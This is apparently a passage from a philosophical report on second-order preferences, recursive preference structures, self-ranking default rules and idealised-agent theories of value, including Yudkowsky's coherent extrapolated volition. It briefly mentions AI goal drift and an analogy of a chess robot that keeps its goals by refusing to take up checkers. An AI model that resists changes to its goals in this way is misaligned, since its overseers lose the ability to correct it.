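Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those goals are. Another participant in the discussion expects an AI's goals to emerge from a complex system rather than from a utility function written into it. He adds that this would not make the system safe, and cites work by Dan Hendrycks, who treats goal drift as a danger in itself.

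## Preferences about one's own preferences

The argument for protecting one's goals applies to an agent that judges a preference by the choices it leads to. People also care about their preferences for other reasons. A man may crave a drink every evening and wish he didn't, even when there is nothing in the house to drink. His wish is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. A ranking of outcomes that leaves it out is an incomplete account of what he values.

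### The unwilling addict

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts who both want to take the drug and also want to refrain. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to refrain. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say he did so against his will. The other addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, does not care which desire he acts on. According to Frankfurt, people have free will when the desire they act on is the one they want to act on.

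A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats drug addicts wants to feel their craving so he can understand them better, but he does not want to take the drug.

Richard Jeffrey brought such cases into decision theory in *Preference among Preferences* (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). His framework lets people rank propositions about their own preferences, such as "I prefer abstaining to smoking". Suppose a smoker is thinking about tomorrow. The table shows how desirable he finds each combination of preference and act, with its probability in brackets.

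| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers smoking | 4 (0.6) | 1 (0.3) |
| Prefers abstaining | 0 (0) | 6 (0.1) |

Smoking has a desirability of 4. Abstaining has a desirability of (0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 6)/0.4 = 2.25, because he would probably be fighting a craving. He therefore prefers to smoke. But preferring to smoke has a desirability of (0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 1)/0.9 = 3, while preferring to abstain has a desirability of 6, so he would rather prefer to abstain. These two preferences are consistent.

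This works only because he cares about what he prefers as well as what he does. Suppose smoking were worth 4 and abstaining 1, whatever he preferred. Preferring smoking would still have a desirability of 3, but preferring abstaining would have a desirability of only 1, since it would lead him to abstain. He would then want to keep the preference he has, like the chess robot that refuses to take up checkers. Some philosophers argue on similar grounds that a minimally rational person must prefer her actual preferences, and that Jeffrey's analysis therefore does not fit the unwilling addict.

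Another diagnosis is that the addict ranks abstaining first and his craving makes him act against that ranking. A mentalist can accept this, but a behaviourist cannot, since the addict's choices show only that he takes the drug. If the diagnosis is right, the addict can be unwilling without a second-order preference, though he may also have one, such as a preference to be rid of the craving.

In *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974), Amartya Sen used second-order preferences to think about morality, suggesting that a moral view could take the form of a ranking of preference rankings. Suppose two herders share a pasture. Each gets 3 by grazing freely while the other holds back, 2 if both hold back, 1 if neither does, and 0 by holding back alone. Each does better by grazing freely whatever the other does, so both get 1. If each preferred to hold back as long as the other did too, they could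 both get 2. A herder can rank these more cooperative preferences above her own, even if she judges the results by her current preferences. She can also rank other sets of preferences, such as a saint's or a miser's, which expresses more of her moral views than just wishing her preferences were different.

### What ranks the second-order preferences?

If a person chooses her preferences according to her second-order preferences, we can ask where the second-order preferences came from. Pivato (2024), in *Universal recursive preference structures*, explains that someone with no choice over her preferences is arguably not autonomous. To be fully autonomous, she would also have to choose her second-order preferences, presumably according to third-order preferences, and so on without end.

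The number of possible rankings also grows quickly with each level. There are 6 ways to rank three drinks without ties, and 720 ways to rank those 6 rankings. The number of ways to rank those 720 has more than 1,700 digits, and nobody has considered more than a few of them.

Frankfurt thought that a person can stop the regress of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. She then has no further question about whether she wants to want it. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, so adding them to a conflict gives none of them special authority. A decisive commitment does end the person's deliberation, but so would boredom or stubbornness, and Frankfurt has to explain why only the commitment makes the desire her own.

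The regress is a problem for the view that a person's values are her own only if she has chosen or approved them at every level. It is much less of a problem for the claim that she has a ranking, because the unwilling addict wants to be free of his craving whether or not he has asked himself if he should want to be.

### One ranking of types and outcomes

Pivato also objects to ranking preferences separately from outcomes, as each new level of the ladder does. He imagines Scott, who prefers scotch to bourbon, and Bob, who prefers bourbon to scotch. We can ask whether it is better to have Scott's preferences and a glass of bourbon, or Bob's preferences and a glass of scotch. Pivato suggests this ranking, from best to worst:

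- being Scott with scotch
- being Bob with bourbon
- being Bob with scotch
- being Scott with bourbon

Someone with this ranking would rather be Scott if the glass contains scotch and Bob if it contains bourbon, so she can't say whose preferences are better in general. A second-order preference should rank pairs of a preference and an outcome. Likewise, a third-order preference should rank triples that also include a second-order preference, and each further level adds another element.

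Pivato's recursive preference structure replaces all these levels with a set of types and a set of outcomes. A type is a kind of person the agent might be, and each type has one ranking of all pairs of a type and an outcome. If Scott ranks (Bob, bourbon) above (Scott, bourbon), he would rather drink bourbon as Bob than as himself. To find a type's ordinary ranking of drinks, we look only at the pairs that contain that type. Scott ranks (Scott, scotch) above (Scott, bourbon), so he prefers scotch to bourbon.

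A type includes everything the person prefers, about types as well as drinks, so no separate third level is needed. Suppose Bob would rather be Scott, and Scott is glad to be Scott. When Scott compares being himself to being Bob, he is comparing a person who is content with his preferences to one who is not. By ranking types, he therefore also ranks second-order preferences and preferences at every higher level.

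### Types that would rather be each other

Pivato calls a pair of a type and an outcome "recursively optimal" if that type ranks no other pair above it. A person in such a pair would not want to change who she is or what she has. In this report's terms, her preferences are self-endorsing.

Some structures contain no such pair. Suppose Scott and Bob rank the four pairs as follows, from best to worst.

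| Scott's ranking | Bob's ranking |
|---|---|
| Bob with bourbon | Scott with scotch |
| Scott with scotch | Bob with bourbon |
| Bob with scotch | Scott with bourbon |
| Scott with bourbon | Bob with scotch |

No pair of type and drink is optimal for the man in it. Scott with scotch would rather be Bob with bourbon, Bob with bourbon would rather be Scott with scotch, and in the other two pairs each man has the drink he likes less. A man who could change his type at will would go back and forth forever, like the bachelor who would prefer to be single if he married and married if he stayed single. Yet both rankings are complete and transitive, so these axioms do not guarantee that any available ranking is self-endorsing.

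If we swap the first two places in each ranking, Scott most prefers to be Scott with scotch, and Bob most prefers to be Bob with bourbon. Both pairs are optimal, although each man ranks the other's pair second. Swapping both the men's names and the drinks' names leaves the structure unchanged, so any rule that uses only the structure and picks Scott with scotch must also pick Bob with bourbon. To choose between them, we would need more information, such as how strongly each man prefers his own life, measured on a common scale.

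Being recursively optimal is also a low standard. A type with no preference between any two pairs ranks nothing above being itself with scotch, or above being itself with bourbon, so both pairs are optimal. An agent that could adopt any preferences could therefore always satisfy Pivato's condition by ceasing to prefer anything. A person who satisfies the condition would not want to change, but this may be because she has found preferences worth having or because she no longer cares.

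### Why no structure contains every ranking

Two types and two drinks make four pairs, which have 24 possible rankings without ties. Scott and Bob hold only two of these. We could add 22 more types to hold the rest, but 24 types and two drinks make 48 pairs, which have about 10⁶¹ rankings. Adding types always adds more rankings than types.

Pivato points out that even if there are infinitely many types, the set of all possible preference orders over the pairs is larger than the set of types. We can prove this with a version of Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, by building an order that belongs to no type. For each type, we reverse how it ranks being itself with scotch against being itself with bourbon. If the type has no preference between them, we put scotch first. Since Scott prefers being Scott with scotch, the new order puts Scott with bourbon above Scott with scotch. It likewise puts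 Bob with scotch above Bob with bourbon.

No type can hold this order, because it differs from every type's order on at least one comparison. If we add a third type, Dee, who holds it, we create two new pairs, Dee with scotch and Dee with bourbon. We can then build another order that also differs from Dee's in how it ranks those two pairs.

Pivato avoids this problem by considering only continuous orders. An order is continuous if every strict preference in it still holds after small enough changes to the things it compares. For example, if someone prefers a large scotch to a small one, she should still prefer the large one if it has one drop less. Applying this to types requires some notion of how similar two types are. Suppose the types form a smooth range from people who love scotch to people who love bourbon, with someone in the middle who has no preference between the drinks.

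The diagonal argument now fails. The new order has to put bourbon first for types on the scotch side of the range and scotch first for types on the bourbon side. If it put either drink first for the type in the middle, continuity would require it to do the same for similar types on both sides, which it can't. It must therefore rank the drinks equally for the middle type. But that type also ranks them equally, so the new order no longer differs from the preferences of every type.

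This removes one obstacle to a structure that contains all continuous orders. Pivato proves that such a structure exists if the outcomes form a compact metrizable space, as any finite set of outcomes does. The types can then be infinite sequences of zeros and ones. He calls such a structure fully autonomous because an agent could in principle adopt any continuous order over the structure's pairs. These orders may be incomplete or cover only some of the pairs. Pivato's presentation includes a separate result for complete continuous rankings.

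In a fully autonomous structure, several types may have the same preferences, and an agent may still prefer being one of them to being another. Pivato's main theorem is that there is a universal structure without this redundancy, where each continuous order belongs to exactly one type, and that any other such structure can be mapped into it in exactly one way that respects its rankings. Even if the only outcomes are scotch and bourbon, the universal structure has infinitely many types.

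Pivato builds the universal structure from the ladder of preferences that his model was meant to replace. The first level contains all continuous orders over outcomes. The second contains all continuous orders over pairs of a first-level order and an outcome, and each later level uses the previous one in the same way. A type in the universal structure is an infinite sequence with one order from each level, where each order follows from the next if we ignore the extra distinctions between types.

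The universal structure contains an image of every other structure, but that image may omit the preferences that distinguished two types. When the map into the universal structure merges several types, the merged type prefers scotch to bourbon only if the original type ranked every pair with scotch above every pair with bourbon. Scott does not, because he would rather be Bob with bourbon than Bob with scotch. Nor does he rank every pair with bourbon above every pair with scotch, and the same is true of Bob. Merging the two men therefore gives one type with no preference between the drinks, whichever man we start from. It follows from Pivato's definitions that Scott and Bob become a single type in the universal structure.

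### What the counting argument rules out

The counting argument limits which rankings an agent could adopt. If the only types are Scott and Bob, the agent can hold just two of the 24 possible rankings of the four pairs. But Scott's own ranking is still complete even though nobody holds the other 22, because he ranks all four pairs.

To show that Scott had a gap, we would need evidence about how he compares two particular pairs, such as the result of a small-improvement test. The number of possible rankings provides no such evidence.

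The argument does rule out a set of types that includes every possible ranking of its own pairs. Suppose a woman wanted to compare all the preferences she could conceivably have, including every preference about those preferences. Without a restriction such as continuity, no set of types would be large enough for her to rank. Continuity makes such a set possible, but it excludes some preferences that people may have. Someone who refuses to tell any lie may strictly prefer perfect honesty with £10 to a lie with £1,000, however small the lie. Her preference reverses only when there is no lie at all, so her ranking is not continuous. Pivato's universal structure therefore leaves out absolute prohibitions like hers, which were already hard to represent with a utility function.

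### Valuing the act of choosing

In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, Ji (2024) defines second-order preferences by behaviour, so that a person prefers a preference if she prefers to behave as though she had it. Ji distinguishes this from a desire about one's own desires. For example, a man who has decided not to kill may still wish he had no desire to kill, but Ji's model concerns only the decision.

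Ji's agent does not care about outcomes at all. It ranks acts of choosing, each of which consists of an option x and the menu A from which someone chooses it. Under Ji's axioms, the value of such an act is

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)),

where v represents the preference that the agent thinks the person should ideally have, and r(A) is a reference option from the menu. One axiom requires that for any two menus, we can find an option in each such that choosing one is exactly as good as choosing the other. For example, throwing away $10 when the only alternative is to throw away $100 may be just as reasonable as taking $90 over nothing. This keeps the agent from preferring a menu just because it contains better things.

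Suppose an alcoholic's ideal preference assigns a value of 3 to coffee and 0 to beer. If he judges his choice against the best option on the menu, choosing coffee has a value of 3 − 3 = 0 and choosing beer has a value of 0 − 3 = −3. He can feel guilt but not pride, so he would rather have no choice if there is any chance that he will take the beer. If he judges his choice against the worst option, choosing coffee has a value of 3 − 0 = 3 and choosing beer has a value of 0 − 0 = 0, so he can feel pride but not guilt.

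The reference may also depend on what he expects himself to do. If he expects to choose beer, choosing coffee is worth 3. Now suppose he could also spend the evening with a niece he adores, which has a value of 10 under v. He is sure to choose this, so it becomes his reference, and choosing it is worth 10 − 10 = 0. The evening with her is better than one spent drinking coffee, but he has no reason to be proud of choosing it.

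Pivato thinks we should evaluate a person's preferences together with what he gets, so he can compare being Scott, who prefers scotch, with scotch to being Scott with bourbon. Ji's model doesn't allow this comparison. In it, a person who exhibits a preference for scotch over bourbon has chosen the scotch, so there is no case in which he has that preference but gets bourbon. If bourbon is the only option, taking it shows no preference, and Ji's axioms make all such forced choices equally good. The model is well suited to representing an addict's pride in resisting his craving, but it cannot represent his wish not to have the craving.

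### Choosing a later self's tastes

Hayashi's *Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice* (2024) starts from a puzzle about a woman who wants to acquire a taste for complex music. If she does not like such music now, listening to it after she acquires the taste looks like a mistake, but if she already likes it, she has no taste to acquire.

Hayashi's answer is that she cares about the welfare of her later self. In his model, her present self ranks triples made of what she consumes now, the course of her life from the next period, and the preferences her next self will have. Under his axioms, we can represent her ranking by

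U_θ(c, z, θ′) = W_θ(c, φ(U_θ′(z))).

Here θ stands for her present preferences, θ′ for her next self's preferences, c for her present consumption, and z for her later life. The function φ converts her next self's utility into a number that her present self can use. It may depend on both θ and θ′, but it always increases with her next self's utility, and W increases with φ.

Suppose her present taste would give her a utility of 6 from folk songs and 1 from complex music, and the new taste would give her 4 and 10. She counts the utility of a self with the new taste at 80 per cent. Her present consumption is worth 5, and music lessons would reduce it to 4. If W adds the two parts, keeping her taste is worth 5 + 6 = 11 and changing it is worth 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 12, so she takes the lessons. She would give up as much as 2 units of present utility for them. If she counted the new self's utility at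 only half, changing would be worth 4 + 5 = 9 and she would keep her taste.

The 80 per cent serves the same purpose as the weights and common scale that Pettigrew needs to combine a person's selves. Hayashi accepts that, because the new self's utilities have no fixed unit, an observer cannot tell how much of the person's decision comes from those utilities and how much from the way her present self converts them.

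Stigler and Becker would say the lessons give her a skill and leave her preferences unchanged. Hayashi can describe the same purchase as an investment in new preferences, at a price she may or may not be willing to pay. In an earlier model that Hayashi developed with Takeoka in 2022, the decision is a problem of self-control. Her present self thinks she should change her tastes but is tempted to keep them.

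One of Hayashi's axioms limits whom the newer model can describe. It requires the woman's present self to rank later lives exactly as her next self will, whatever preferences that next self might have. This is reasonable for music, since if she is going to love complex music, she should want her later self to hear it. But Parfit's nobleman violates the axiom because he wants to give away land that he expects to want to keep. The unwilling addict also violates it if he locks up his supply for a day when he knows he will want it. In Hayashi's model, a person can choose her next self's preferences but cannot then want to overrule them.

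Hayashi calls his model a dynamic counterpart of Pivato's, which does not include time. If a life has a last period, the regress ends there, because the self in that period has no successor and ranks only what it consumes. The self before it ranks that consumption together with the last self's preferences, and we can work backwards in this way to the present. Each self ranks only the preferences of later selves, never its own, so the counting argument does not apply. But the present self's preferences are given rather than chosen, so the model will not satisfy someone who thinks autonomy requires a person to choose all her preferences.

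Where people start also affects how their preferences change over time. Hayashi applies the model to people who can spend resources on becoming more patient, and cites his own earlier result that two people who differ only in their initial wealth and patience may move in opposite directions. Someone who starts with enough of both invests in more patience, saves more as a result, and can then invest still more, while someone who starts with too little of both invests less, becomes less patient and saves less.

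## Priorities that determine their own order

A person can value honesty and kindness without having ranked every outcome in which she might show them. Each value gives her reasons to act, and when these conflict, she needs to know which has priority. If her reasons and their priorities settled every comparison between outcomes, they would give her a ranking. But she may also have reasons about priority, such as a promise to put her son's interests first. She then has to use her reasons to work out their order, and the result may depend on the order she is trying to find.

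### Default rules with a fixed order

Logicians study such conflicts with default rules, which allow a reasoner to draw a conclusion from a premise unless something counts against it. Raymond Reiter published the first system of default logic in 1980. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty uses default rules to explain how reasons support conclusions and actions. In his account, a premise is a reason when it holds and some default rule leads from it to a conclusion.

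Suppose that Peter is a student and that students are adults. Adults normally have jobs, but students normally don't. The student rule has priority because it is more specific, so we conclude that Peter has no job. Priority can also come from reliability or authority.

Horty tests whether a reasoner can accept a set of rules together. We add the set's conclusions to the known facts and ask which rules are binding. A rule is binding if it meets three conditions:

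- The facts and the set's conclusions imply its premise.
- They do not contradict its conclusion.
- No rule with higher priority, whose premise they also imply, leads to a contrary conclusion.

A set is stable if it contains all the binding rules and no others. The set containing only the student rule is stable, because the student rule's conclusion contradicts the adult rule's. This keeps the adult rule from being binding, and nothing keeps the student rule from being binding. The set containing only the adult rule is not stable, because the student rule has priority and leads to the opposite conclusion.

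Horty also requires that support begin with the facts. Otherwise, someone could accept the rule "if Peter is honest, conclude that he is honest" and treat his honesty as established. The set of accepted rules would be stable, but only because this rule supplies its own premise.

### Letting the rules settle the order

In *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic*, Brewka (1994) objected that existing systems either required people to state all the relevant priorities in advance or based priorities only on how specific the rules were. Lawyers often argue about which rule has priority, so he wanted a logic in which priorities could be derived as conclusions.

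His legal example concerns a lender who has taken possession of a ship as security for a loan. She wants to know whether her claim is "perfected", which broadly means that it holds against other creditors. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which is state law, possession is enough. Under the federal Ship Mortgage Act, she must file a financing statement, which she has not done. The Code takes priority if later law prevails, because it is newer, but the Act takes priority if higher law prevails, because it is federal.

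To handle such cases, Horty lets default rules have conclusions about priority. He adds two axioms: priority is transitive, and if one rule has priority over another, the second does not have priority over the first. For each set of rules S, he then defines an order:

δ′ has priority over δ under S if and only if the facts and the conclusions of S imply that it does.

A set passes Horty's new test only if it passes the old one under the order that the set itself implies. This resembles Pivato's condition of recursive optimality, because the set must meet a standard that comes from the set itself.

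Two sets pass in the ship case. One contains the Code and the later-law principle, and the other contains the Act and the higher-law principle. A set with the Code and the higher-law principle would fail, because the order it implies puts the Act first. If the higher-law principle also has priority over the later-law principle, only the set with the Act passes, and the lender's claim is not perfected.

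Brewka's 1994 method is similar. It first constructs the possible sets of conclusions without using the priorities they contain, then discards any set that it cannot reconstruct under an order compatible with those priorities. In *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences*, Brewka later proposed a more cautious method that builds up the conclusions in steps. In the ship case, it starts from the facts and the priority of the higher-law principle, then derives that the Act has priority over the Code, and then that the claim is not perfected. If nobody has ranked the two principles, it draws no conclusion about the claim.

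### Order of application and order of importance

Delgrande and Schaub (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in Default Logic*, distinguish between a prescriptive order of rules, which specifies which rules to apply first, and a descriptive one, which shows which rules are most desirable to apply.

Suppose a man has three rules, from highest to lowest priority: walk in the evenings if he has a dog, stay in during the evenings, and get a dog. If he applies them in order, the first rule doesn't apply because he has no dog yet, so he decides to stay in. He then gets a dog that he will not walk. On the descriptive reading, he should get the dog and walk it, because he can then follow his most important rule. Horty's test gives the same answer.

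Delgrande and Schaub favour the prescriptive reading and attribute the result to the order. The walking rule cannot apply until the man has a dog, so they would have him first consider getting one. This is sensible advice for someone designing a reasoning system. But ranking outcomes by what the man values requires the descriptive reading, because he may have to decide first about something that matters less to him.

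### Reasons to disregard a reason

Some reasons exclude others from consideration. Horty discusses Joseph Raz's example of Colin, who is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school offers a good education, but choosing it would undermine public education. Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests, so he must disregard the harm to public education.

Some philosophers treat this as an extreme case of low priority, in which the reason's weight falls to zero. Horty objects with an example about three officers. A captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The soldier should obey the captain. But if the colonel's order worked by lowering the major's order below some priority threshold, the captain's lower-ranking order would have fallen below it too.

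The threshold view works better when priority measures reliability. If a trusted mathematician says that a colleague is too unreliable to believe, we should also ignore anyone less reliable than that colleague. So an order of priority alone does not determine which reasons an agent may disregard. A ranking inferred from the reasons Colin acts on would also leave out his concern for public education, which he still has.

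### Two principles that rank each other

Legal principles can also apply to themselves. Suppose legislators enacted both the later-law principle and the higher-law principle, so each has a date and an authority. In the two examples below, each principle is a single rule that determines only which of the two principles has priority.

In the first illustration, the later-law principle is an old federal rule and the higher-law principle is a recent state rule. Each principle gives priority to the other, because the higher-law principle is newer and the later-law principle has higher authority. In the second illustration, the later-law principle is the recent state rule and the higher-law principle is the old federal one, so each principle gives priority to itself.

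| Accepted set | Binding if each favours the other | Binding if each favours itself |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both | Both |
| Later law only | Neither | Later law |
| Higher law only | Neither | Higher law |
| Both | Neither | Neither |

A set of accepted rules is stable if exactly those rules are binding. When each principle favours the other, no set is stable. For example, if we accept only the later-law principle, it gives priority to the higher-law principle, which leads to the contrary conclusion. The later-law principle is therefore not binding. The higher-law principle is not binding either, because its conclusion contradicts what we have accepted. Accepting neither principle fails because nothing then counts against either, and accepting both fails because their conclusions contradict each other.

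When each principle favours itself, we can accept either one alone, and it will have priority by its own standard. The two options have the same structure, so we would need a reason beyond the principles themselves to choose between them.

### Payoffs that depend on whether a choice is rational

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, describes similar puzzles about individual choices. Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. Mr Z., whom Adam rightly regards as trustworthy and a perfect reasoner, offers him another $100 if he chooses irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, but if Adam does so to get the bonus, his choice is rational and he loses the bonus. If he then decides that taking both is the irrational choice, taking both to get the bonus becomes rational, so he would not get the bonus that way either.

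This resembles the case in which each principle favours the other, because whichever option Adam picks, the other then seems better. Gaifman concludes that Adam should ignore the offer and take $20. He defends a principle of acyclicity, under which a person's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the option but not to her choosing it. An exception is signalling, as when someone meets a friend at the airport so that the friend will know she chose to come.

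In a companion puzzle, Mr Z. offers the bonus for choosing rationally. Adam takes both boxes and gets $120, but the bonus gives him no additional reason to do so. If the second box were locked and opening it cost $11, he would be paying $11 for $10, which would be irrational, so he would lose the bonus too. Like the rule about Peter's honesty, the bonus can support the choice only if something else already supports it.

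In Gaifman's more realistic case, Eve is thinking of lending a friend money. Cassandra, who has been right in seven of eight predictions, advises against it and predicts that Eve will lend the money anyway. Eve takes advice from anyone who has been right at least 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise follows her heart, which tells her to lend. If she refuses, Cassandra's record falls to 7/9, or 78 per cent, so Eve should have followed her heart. If she lends, the record rises to 8/9, or 89 per cent, so she should have taken the advice. Gaifman solves the problem by not allowing Eve to use her present choice as evidence of Cassandra's reliability. She should judge Cassandra by the existing record and refuse the loan.

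Adam's ranking of outcomes causes no trouble. He prefers $110 to $20 throughout, and he would get the $110 if he took one box on a whim. His difficulty is that he cannot rationally use the offer as a reason for his choice. However, the acyclicity principle seems to exclude some things that people value, such as the pride that Ji's alcoholic takes in choosing coffee over beer. Gaifman can say that the alcoholic chooses coffee for the feeling that comes with resisting, or to impress his later self. But a person may value having chosen well even if it brings no such feeling and nobody, including his later self, ever learns of it.

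### The desire to be badly off

The philosopher Ben Bradley raised a similar problem for desire theories of welfare, according to which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Bradford Skow later discussed how desire theorists might answer it.

Suppose each of a woman's desires adds its strength to her welfare if satisfied and subtracts it if not, and she is badly off if her welfare is below zero. She has only two desires, an unsatisfied one of strength 5 for an apple and one of strength 10 to be badly off. Whether she is badly off then has no consistent answer. If she is badly off, her second desire is satisfied, so her welfare is −5 + 10 = 5 and she is not badly off. If she is not badly off, neither desire is satisfied, so her welfare is −5 − 10 = −15 and she is badly off.

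If she wanted just as strongly to be well off, both answers would be consistent. Being well off would satisfy the desire and give her a welfare of 5, while being badly off would frustrate it and give her −15. The theory would not determine which was her actual welfare, just as two principles that each favour themselves do not determine which has priority.

A desire theorist could reply that the woman can partly satisfy her desire to be badly off. Suppose she satisfies it completely at a welfare of −10 or below, not at all at 10 or above, and proportionately in between. At −2.5, she satisfies five eighths of the desire. The satisfied part adds 6.25 to her welfare and the unsatisfied part subtracts 3.75, so with the apple her total is −5 + 6.25 − 3.75 = −2.5, which matches the level we assumed. The reply works if she wants to be as badly off as possible, but not if she wants only to be below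 zero, because that desire can't be partly satisfied.

The contradiction arises only when the woman's ranking depends on her welfare and her welfare depends on how well she does by that ranking. If welfare is something other than getting what one wants, such as pleasure, she can rank the least pleasant outcomes highest without contradiction, so the puzzle does not show that people cannot want to be badly off.

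### Forbidding self-reference

Gaifman forbids reasons that refer to one's own choosing. Adam must then ignore the bonus, but he still has an ordinary reason to take both boxes. A similar remedy for the legal principles would forbid rules that bear on their own priority. Nothing would then be left to rank the principles, and the lender still would not know whether her claim is perfected.

The ban also excludes harmless views. A woman may think that moral reasons outrank all others, and that this is itself a moral requirement. If none of her other reasons conflict with this view, she can accept it under Horty's test. Forbidding it might make her values easier to rank, but the ranking would no longer fully capture them.

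The ban also doesn't guarantee a stable set. In one of Horty's examples, two rules have a fixed order and neither mentions priority. The first rule might be to conclude that a beach will be quiet. The second, which has higher priority, might be that if the beach will be quiet, people will come and it will not be quiet. Accepting the first rule triggers the second, which defeats the first, but without the first rule nothing triggers the second. To exclude such cases, we would also have to ban cycles among ordinary rules.

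Andersen and Rendsvig, in *Believing in Default Rules*, change the logic instead. They let a rule influence beliefs even if its premise is not established. Someone who accepts that a struck match lights can believe "if I strike this match, it will light" before striking it. Similarly, the second beach rule on its own supports "if the beach will be quiet, it will not be quiet", which implies that it will not be quiet. Their system always produces a consistent set of beliefs, but it takes the order of priority as given, so this does not show that rules which determine their own order will also produce a consistent set.

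### Sorting priorities into levels

Gaifman suggests a less restrictive remedy, in which people have norms at several levels and each norm applies only to the levels below it. For example, someone who dislikes being guided by money alone can use this higher-level attitude to choose how she will decide. In the ship case, the two laws are at the lowest level, the two principles are above them, and a rule that ranks the principles is at the top.

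Levels work well if something settles the order at the top. Otherwise the disagreement moves up a level, much as second-order preferences lead to third-order ones. Suppose we divide each legal principle into separate rules, one for each level. If each principle gives priority to rules of its own kind, either the later-law rules or the higher-law rules can win at every level, so there are still two stable sets.

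If each principle gives priority to the other, dividing each one into levels produces a stable set where there was none before, but the verdict then depends on the number of levels. Suppose the later-law rule wins at the top. It gives priority to the higher-law rule one level down, which gives priority to the later-law rule below that, and so on. With one level of principles above the laws, the Code prevails and the lender's claim is perfected. With two levels and the later-law rule again winning at the top, the Act prevails. Anyone who derives a single ranking from an agent's values therefore has to supply both the order at the top and a reason for stopping at that level.

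### Accepting no order or several

We could instead accept that some sets of reasons have no stable order. Horty thinks this may be harmless for a cautious reasoner, who accepts only what every stable set supports. But if there are no stable sets, every statement and its opposite meet this condition, so the reasoner needs a separate rule for such cases.

In Brewka's 1994 system, two rules that each gave the other priority could eliminate every acceptable set of conclusions. He later called it "highly questionable" that uncertain information about priorities should have this effect. For example, a conflict between two principles about ships should not prevent someone from concluding that Peter has no job. Brewka's later system leaves the priority between the two rules undecided but can still draw conclusions about other matters. It is also quick to compute, in time that grows at most with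 the cube of the number of rules. However, it can miss reasonable conclusions, partly because it never weighs groups of rules against each other. Each conclusion it fails to draw about an agent's priorities may leave a gap in a ranking of outcomes.

When several sets are stable, a reasoner can pick one arbitrarily, accept what any of them supports, or accept only what they all support. If she accepts whatever any set supports, she may have to conclude that she both ought and ought not to do something. Horty considers this a possible account of moral conflict. But if one set puts A above B and another puts B above A, accepting both orderings does not produce a ranking.

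Accepting only what all the sets support is like saying a graduate prefers one career only if all her utility functions favour it. Horty shows that such agreement can be misleading. Suppose a man will put down a deposit on a yacht only if he expects to inherit half a million dollars. His brother says their mother will leave her half million to the man and their father will leave his to the brother. His sister says their father will leave his half million to the man and their mother will leave hers to the sister. Both accounts imply that the man will inherit enough, but they could both be wrong, and he would then lose his deposit. The agreement is more reassuring if one account must be right. When the sets represent different ways of ordering a person's own values, their agreement is reliable only if they include every order she could reasonably adopt.

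In his review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason (2012) doubts that an agent choosing between plans should accept everything that at least one stable set supports, or only what all of them support. What several plans have in common may not be a workable plan. Suppose one stable set supports a graduate becoming a lawyer, another supports her joining an orchestra, and both require her to leave her present job. If she does only what they agree on, she will be unemployed. She has to choose one of the plans, and her reasons and their priorities do not determine which.

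## The ranking an idealised agent would have

A graduate whose reasons support both law and the orchestra could ask what she would choose if she knew more and thought more clearly. Many philosophers think the answer determines what she values. They imagine an idealised agent, an improved version of a person, and say that an outcome is good for the real person because the idealised agent would prefer it, or would want her to have it. If the idealised agent had a complete ranking, it would fill the gaps in the graduate's ranking. The idealised agent's ranking might also be permanent, since an agent with nothing left to learn would get no new information that could change its mind.

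Henry Sidgwick gave an early version in the nineteenth century, connecting what is desirable with what a person would desire if she could foresee perfectly, in feeling as well as in thought, what it would be like to get it. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) shows why actual desires seem inadequate. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they would be miserable together. Someone else may have no desire for pineapple because she has never tasted it, although she would love it.

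### Five versions of the proposal

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments, while nobody praises or blames her for what she comes to want. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or result from it. Suppose a man hoards money because he went hungry as a child. Whenever he feels the urge to hoard, he pictures his large savings and everything they could buy. If the urge would fade, it is irrational by Brandt's test.

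Brandt counted only facts available to the person, including the science of her day. According to Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a blog post that surveys this debate, Loeb (1995) objected that a person's good would then depend implausibly on when she lived.

Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him worse. A fully and vividly informed Lonnie, who made no mistakes in reasoning, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton's formulation avoids a problem with copying what the idealised agent wants for itself. A woman who knew everything would have no use for a map, but would want her lost and uninformed self to buy one.

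In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith also requires the adviser to have coherent desires. A person who wants to help her neighbour, her colleague and a stranger on the train might make sense of these desires by acquiring a general desire to help people, and then drop desires that fit badly with it. Smith expected all fully rational people to end up with the same desires about what to do in any given situation. Elsewhere he uses Gary Watson's example of a squash player who is furious after losing. A fully rational player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But the actual player would hit the winner if he got that close, so his rational self would want him to leave the court.

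In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis took valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, a kind of second-order preference. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning with the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Sobel notes that Lewis required accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes what a very powerful AI should aim at if its builders do not trust themselves to write down the right goals. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred would want box B if he knew more.

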